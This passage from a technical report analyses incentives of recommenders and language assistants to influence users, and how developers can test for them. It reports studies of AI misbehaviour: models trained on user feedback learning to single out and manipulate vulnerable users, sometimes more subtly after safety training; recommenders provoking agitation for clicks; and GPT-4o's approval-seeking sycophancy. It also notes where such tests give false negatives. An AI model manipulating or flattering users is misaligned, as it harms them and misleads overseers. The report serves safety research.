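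The 2024 paper compares eight objectives and finds that each one either can allow unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives permits influence only if every version of the person the system could produce would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition, because Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer want opposite things.

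More recent work takes up the same problem for AI assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system closely aligned with a user's past preferences will fit worse as its surroundings change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personal assistants but acknowledges that they might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

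*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of ruling it out, by capping how far a system can move a person's preferences from a baseline, both in one step and in total. If nobody can observe the preferences directly, one can compare the choices they would lead to in a fixed situation. Such a limit does not remove the control incentive. Suppose the recommender may raise the share of agitated users by at most 10 percentage points. Provocative posts raise it by 36 points, so the recommender can show them to about 28 percent of users, chosen at random, and get 4.08 clicks on average. It therefore still gains by raising the share of agitated users by the full 10 points.

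### Impact measures

An impact measure subtracts a penalty from the agent's utility when a variable departs from its baseline. Suppose the recommender loses 5 for each user whose mood differs from what neutral posts would have produced. If it cannot see moods, provocative posts score 4.8 − 0.36 × 5 = 3.0 and neutral posts score 3.8, so it chooses neutral posts. Any penalty above about 2.8 would have this effect.

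A path-specific objective and an impact measure lead to the same choice but create different incentives. With an impact measure, the later mood still affects the agent's utility through both clicks and the penalty, so the recommender has a control incentive to hold the mood at its baseline. If it showed neutral posts but users ended up in the moods that provocative posts produce, its score would fall from 3.8 to 2.72 − 1.8 = 0.92.

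This matters when someone else is influencing the users. Suppose a political campaign will agitate half of all calm users, and the recommender can prevent this with soothing posts that earn only 3 clicks. A path-specific objective that fixes the mood at calm gives neutral posts a score of 5, so the recommender shows those and does not prevent the agitation. Suppose the objective instead counts actual clicks and subtracts 5 for each user whose mood differs from their earlier one. Neutral posts then score 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 and soothing posts score 3, so the recommender shows soothing posts and protects its users from the campaign.

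The same penalty can work against people whose moods would improve. In the example where three quarters of agitated users calm down if they see neutral posts, the recommender earns 1.75 more clicks from each agitated user by keeping them agitated. Penalizing departures from the earlier mood raises this advantage to 5.5. If the penalty is instead for departing from the mood that neutral posts would have produced, keeping users agitated scores 6 − 0.75 × 5 = 2.25, less than the 4.25 for letting them calm down.

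Impact measures can be easier to estimate because they can compare groups, without working out how a particular user would have reacted to different posts. A developer can show neutral posts to a random group of users, show the recommender's choices to the rest, and compare the share of each group that ends up agitated. But this comparison misses changes that cancel out, so a recommender that agitated one user in ten and calmed another one in ten would appear to have no effect.

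### When each change fits

Hiding a state makes sense if the developer objects to the agent's only use for it and no other input reveals it. This applies to the assistant that steered vulnerable users, and to the grade predictor if one considers the influence of race through the high school unfair.

A path-specific objective suits states that nobody should try to manage, such as a user's tastes or political opinions, provided they are stable enough to withstand ordinary use of the product. It leaves users free to discover new interests. An impact measure is suitable when the developer can defend a particular baseline and wants the system to resist departures from it, whatever their cause. A platform worried that outside groups are drawing its users into extremism may want this, but it must then accept a recommender that deliberately influences what people believe.

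None of these changes suits a product meant to change people. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The assistant in the earlier example explained the method because it was rewarded for solved tasks. If the developers protect the user's skill from the assistant's influence, an explanation scores 0.6 instead of 0.9 and a finished answer still scores 0.7, so the assistant gives the answer instead of teaching.

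Protecting skill works better when the reward is a continued subscription. Both replies then score 0.8, so the assistant no longer gains by keeping users dependent, but it also has no incentive to teach them. Developers who want users to learn would have to reward improvement in skill, which would deliberately make skill a target.

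## Checking a trained system: from a diagram to behaviour

The tests so far apply to optimal policies for an objective written into a diagram. Training may stop short of the optimum, or it may produce a system that pursues something else. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and collects a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one such agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. In a designer's diagram, the coin would have been the source of utility and there would have been a response incentive on its position, but the trained agent did not respond to that position. Agents trained on levels with coins in many different places did go after the coin.

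A developer therefore has to test the trained system as well. Everitt and colleagues argue that most kinds of incentive can't be inferred without a causal model of the world, so observing behaviour can't replace the diagram. The tester also needs the diagram to decide what to vary and what to hold fixed.

### Response: change the state and compare the outputs

To test for a response, the tester freezes the trained system, runs it on pairs of cases that differ only in the human state, and compares its behaviour. Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so the tester has to run each version many times. Say an assistant endorses a doubtful plan in 60 of 100 runs when the user sounds confident and 40 of 100 when the user sounds unsure. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 200 experiments. With 10 runs of each version, 6 against 4 would be very weak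 evidence of a response. Rewording a prompt can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the user, so it helps to include a comparison in which only an irrelevant detail changes.

A tester can easily change the wrong variable. The university's grade predictor responds to race only through the applicant's high school. A tester who edits the race on an application but not the school will see no change in the predicted grade, and may wrongly conclude that race has no influence. Similarly, if a recommender infers mood from typing speed, editing a mood field that it never reads will have no effect. The tester has to change the user's actual mood and let the typing change with it, which requires volunteers or a good simulation of users.

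A clear difference in behaviour shows that this system responds to the state. It doesn't show that the best performance required a response, because training may have produced one of several equally good policies. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since the system may respond only to a few people. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, as in the earlier steering example, a tester needs 149 randomly chosen users for a 95 percent chance of including at least one vulnerable user.

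### Information: offer the state at a price

Value of information predicts how much reward a system would give up to learn something. A tester can let the system query the human state in exchange for a small deduction from its reward and see whether it does. The recommender that observes nothing gains 0.6 clicks from knowing a user's mood, so it should make the query when the deduction is 0.5 clicks but not when it is 0.7. The deduction at which it stops querying is an estimate of the value of information.

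The estimate depends on what information the system already has. A recommender that sees typing speed can infer mood correctly for 80 percent of users. Learning the actual mood adds 0.57 clicks on average when the typing suggests a calm user and 0.27 when it suggests an agitated one, so the recommender should give up 0.5 clicks to learn it only in the first case. A system that rarely asks may therefore already have most of the information it needs.

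The ordinary recommender can only choose posts, so its developers would have to retrain it with the query as an extra option. They could also train one version with the mood and one without, and compare how many clicks each earns. If the version with the mood had learned badly and earned 5.1 clicks instead of 5.4, they would estimate the value at 0.3 instead of 0.6.

Language assistants can ask questions without retraining, but they may ask out of habit. To check for this, a tester can offer an irrelevant fact with the same penalty for asking, and can change the answer to the relevant question to see whether the system acts differently. The penalty must also meet the requirement in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an incentive affect either what an agent can do or what it receives. Telling the assistant about a penalty may do neither. If the assistant has ten tool calls for a task and each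 question about the user uses one, asking leaves fewer calls for the rest of the task.

### Control: remove the gain from changing the person

The control test stops the system's influence on a person from affecting its reward. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that checks whether the agent would act differently if its decision did not influence the variable. To test the recommender that can't see moods, developers can retrain it in a simulation where users keep the moods that neutral posts would leave them in. Provocative posts then get 3.0 clicks and neutral posts 3.8, so the recommender should switch to neutral posts.

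The result depends on which moods the tester holds fixed. If users instead keep the moods that provocative posts produce, the recommender still does best with provocative posts. A tester who ran only this version could conclude that agitation had nothing to do with the choice. The two versions correspond to subtractive and additive intent, and both are worth running.

The table shows what to expect from fully trained versions of the recommender. In the control test, users keep the moods that neutral posts would produce.

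| Test | Recommender that cannot see mood | Recommender that sees mood |
|---|---|---|
| Response: change the earlier mood | Shows the same posts | Changes the posts |
| Information: offer the mood for 0.5 clicks | Pays | Declines, because it already knows |
| Control: hold the later mood fixed and retrain | Switches to neutral posts | Shows the same posts |

The last cell is a false negative. The recommender that sees moods has a control incentive on the later mood of calm users, but it shows them neutral posts and would still do so if its posts had no effect on mood. To find this incentive, the tester has to measure how many clicks depend on the user staying calm, as well as which posts the recommender chooses.

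False positives are possible too. If testers kept volunteers calm by playing them a soothing video, the video might also leave them less time to click on provocative posts, and the recommender could change its posts because of the lost time.

### The system or its training

Two of these tests involve retraining, which can make it unclear exactly what is being tested. The problem is most obvious for a Q-learner, a system that learns to estimate the reward that will follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A Q-learner that recommends posts without data on moods would learn to estimate 3.8 clicks for neutral posts and 4.8 for provocative ones.

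A diagram that treats clicks as this system's utility shows a control incentive on the user's later mood, while one that treats the estimate as its utility shows none. An experiment can help to choose between them. Suppose provocative posts come to agitate only 20 percent of calm users instead of 60 percent, and so earn only 3.6 clicks. A Q-learner that is still learning lowers its estimate from 4.8 to 3.6 and switches to neutral posts. A frozen one keeps its old estimate and continues to show provocative posts, even though neutral posts would now earn more clicks.

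*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by this kind of adaptation, as systems whose policy would change if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. An existing thermostat is not an agent either, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

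Most systems trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, are like the thermostat. The training process adapts to how actions affect the world, but the frozen policy usually does not. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The recommender's control incentive therefore belongs to the policy and its training together. Training selected the model's posts partly because they agitate people, so users could take little comfort if the company truthfully said that its deployed model no longer learns and has no means of pursuing anyone's agitation.

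Language models are harder to classify because a frozen model can adapt to a change in its surroundings if the prompt describes the change. For this reason, Ward and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to treat GPT-4 as an adaptive agent, at least approximately. A tester can therefore run the control test directly on such a model, as well as on its training.

### Finding the agent by experiment

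*Discovering Agents* gives a method for inferring a diagram from experiments. The method gives every variable a second node, called its mechanism, which represents the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. For example, the mechanism of the later mood includes the chance that provocative posts agitate a calm user. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, and ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right 10 percent of the time, going right succeeds 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The mouse's policy therefore depends on the mechanism that places the cheese.

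Applied to the recommender, the method has three steps.

1. Hold the other mechanisms fixed, change how posts affect moods, and let the system learn again. If its policy changes, it adapts to its influence on people.
2. Repeat the experiment with clicks no longer depending on mood. If the policy stops adapting, the system values the mood only for the clicks it brings. If it still adapts, it values the mood for its own sake.
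3. Repeat it with the posts no longer affecting anything. If the policy stops adapting, the choice of posts is a decision, made for the sake of its consequences.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. The agents must act optimally after every change and must not switch arbitrarily between equally good policies. The experimenters must be able to alter every mechanism and let the agents learn about each alteration. These conditions are reasonable for a simulation, but nobody can change at will how real people react to posts. A company might partly approximate such changes by training separate versions on groups of users who already react differently.

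The same experiment exposes an ambiguity in the earlier remedy of rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks. The diagram shows no control incentive, but Kenton and colleagues point out that whether the recommender has one depends on where the prediction comes from, which the diagram does not specify. If the developers fitted the prediction to past users' clicks, it would fall from 4.8 to 3.6 when users became harder to provoke, and the recommender would change its posts. If the prediction estimated clicks for the user's original mood, it would stay at 3.0 and the recommender would not adapt.

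They conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only when the mechanism of every non-decision variable is independent of all other mechanisms. A click model trained on users' reactions breaks this condition, because it changes when those reactions change. This seriously limits how well incentives can be read from a diagram alone, since developers train many of the parts that such diagrams treat as fixed.

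The actor-critic systems described earlier raise a similar problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, Paul Christiano questioned the whole approach in 2019 because a plausible diagram of such a system, with only the critic as an agent, shows no control incentive on the world. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents, the actor and the critic, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. Merging them into one agent makes the control incentive appear.

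*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same model of the mouse with or without mechanism nodes, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the recommender's diagram leaves out clicks, the procedure may label the user's mood as the utility, as if the system pursued agitation for its own sake.

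The objection shows that the procedure doesn't settle what an agent is. It is a weaker objection to the retraining test, because there a developer can say exactly what changed between two training runs. Whether the policy changed in response is then a factual question that doesn't depend on whether the system counts as an agent.

### Incentives that appear when training changes

A system can pass the control test, then fail it after an apparently minor update. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, describes learners whose outputs change the data they later receive. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. The incentive to make users more predictable is hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. The paper warns that changing the learning algorithm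 or the training regime can cause the learner to start acting on it.

For example, provocative posts might earn 3 clicks today and 6 tomorrow, while neutral posts earn 4 on both days. A learner that adjusts only to the same day's clicks will choose neutral posts. Its developers then train ten copies with slightly different settings and keep the one with the most clicks over two days. Provocative posts earn 9 clicks in that time and neutral posts earn 8, so this selection favours any copy that provokes people. Each copy's learning rule still uses only same-day clicks, so a test of that rule alone would find nothing wrong.

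The control test should cover every stage that selects or adjusts the system, including the developers' choice between versions. A test of last month's model is weak evidence about this month's model if the training has changed since.

Training on approval can also teach a model to manipulate only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest appropriately. In this report's terms, the models used vulnerability as an input to reach their target, approval. Further safety training and using other models to filter out bad responses helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation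 subtler.

The experiment shows that the pattern in the earlier steering example can emerge from training, without anyone programming the assistant to look for vulnerable users. It used 2024 models and simulated people, so it can't show how often deployed assistants do this. Average user ratings would be a poor way to detect the pattern, because the manipulated users give good ratings too.

### Testing a language model's intentions

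Ward and colleagues tried a form of the control test on GPT-4 without retraining it. They gave the model a situation, noted its reply, and then added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome of that reply. If the model then changed its behaviour, they took this as evidence that it had intended to bring about that outcome.

In one case, a user thinks they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

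In another case, researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit when the user asked about breakfast, and stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned bananas. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept trying. This suggests that it was adapting to the outcome it was aiming for, not to any mention of fruit. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it treated "monkey" as a target because it led to "banana", first trying to get the user to say "monkey" and moving on once the user had.

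A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user named the substance and said they already knew how to make it. On a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

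The aspirin case has a milder version of the same problem, because good medical advice changes once an ambulance is on the way. An added sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information, and either could change the reply. The apple comparison is a better design because it alters the conversation in a similar way without achieving the goal.

These were demonstrations with individual prompts to a model from 2023, and they don't provide error rates. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their definition of intent if a system adapts optimally to every change and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. They leave open how far language models meet these conditions. The test also fixes outcomes at the values the model's own behaviour would produce. As in the recommender example, a system can pass this version of the test while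 still relying on its effect on people.

### Whether a promised reward changes anything

Some developers tell an assistant in the prompt that its bonus depends on doing well. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* tests whether this works, using 60 automatically checked tasks in scheduling, planning, filtering tables and answering questions about documents. The models did every task under four conditions, for 240 runs in all. In half of the runs, the prompt said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success.

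With an ordinary budget, the models completed 54 of the 60 tasks with a neutral prompt and 52 with the persuasive one. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 62 percent of the time. When more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and every task could be retried once, the models completed all 60 tasks with either prompt, at more than four times the cost.

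This is only weak evidence that promised rewards have no effect. Almost all of the failures were on the 15 scheduling tasks, where the models succeeded 9 times with the neutral prompt and 8 times with the persuasive one. The other tasks left little room for improvement. Each task was also run only once per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The paper's general measure, incentive elasticity, divides the percentage change in return on cost by the percentage change in a lever such as a bonus or a computing budget. It is useful for deciding where to spend money, but it doesn't distinguish a system that responds to an incentive from one that has better resources. Sending a task to a stronger model raises success whether or not either model responds to rewards. A test for a response would keep the model and its budget the same and change only the terms of the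 reward, as the comparison of prompts did. Neither comparison tests for control, which would require giving the model a chance to influence the person who decides on the reward.

### When an assistant agrees too much

An assistant that tells users they are right when they are wrong may be giving too much weight to their beliefs, or it may be seeking their approval. The assistant can use the beliefs as an input because they exist before it replies, and it can target the approval that follows.

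In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

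A diagram of such training allows a control incentive on the user's approval, because the reply affects approval and approval affects the reward. It also allows a response incentive on the user's belief, because that belief affects which reply will please them. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of approval and accuracy, with accuracy scored 1 for an accurate reply and 0 for an inaccurate one. Suppose also that a mistaken user approves of 80 percent of replies that agree and 50 percent of replies that correct the mistake. If accuracy has a weight of w, agreeing earns an average of 0.8 × (1 − w) and correcting earns w + 0.5 × (1 − w). The assistant does better to correct the user when accuracy has more than about 23 percent of the weight and to agree when it has less, so a gradual change in the weights can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

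To find out how much of the agreement came from pursuing approval, developers could train another version on ratings from people who don't know what the user believes. Agreeing with a mistake would then no longer earn extra approval. If the new version corrected users more often, the pursuit of approval would explain the difference. Any excessive agreement that remained would have another cause, perhaps that the system had learned from ordinary conversations that people are usually right about their own affairs.

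A tester with access only to the finished model could vary the user's stated belief and, separately, tell the model that the user will never see its reply. If the model agrees with the user less when told this, approval would seem to affect its choice directly. If it agrees just as much, it may have learned a habit of agreeing because agreement won approval during training.

OpenAI's account supports the answer "both" for the training process, because the added reward depended on approval and agreeing with users was one way to get it. The account doesn't show whether the finished model was pursuing approval or had only learned to agree. OpenAI also reported that the update had looked good in user trials before release. A model trained to please users would be expected to do well in such trials, so they could not have revealed the problem.
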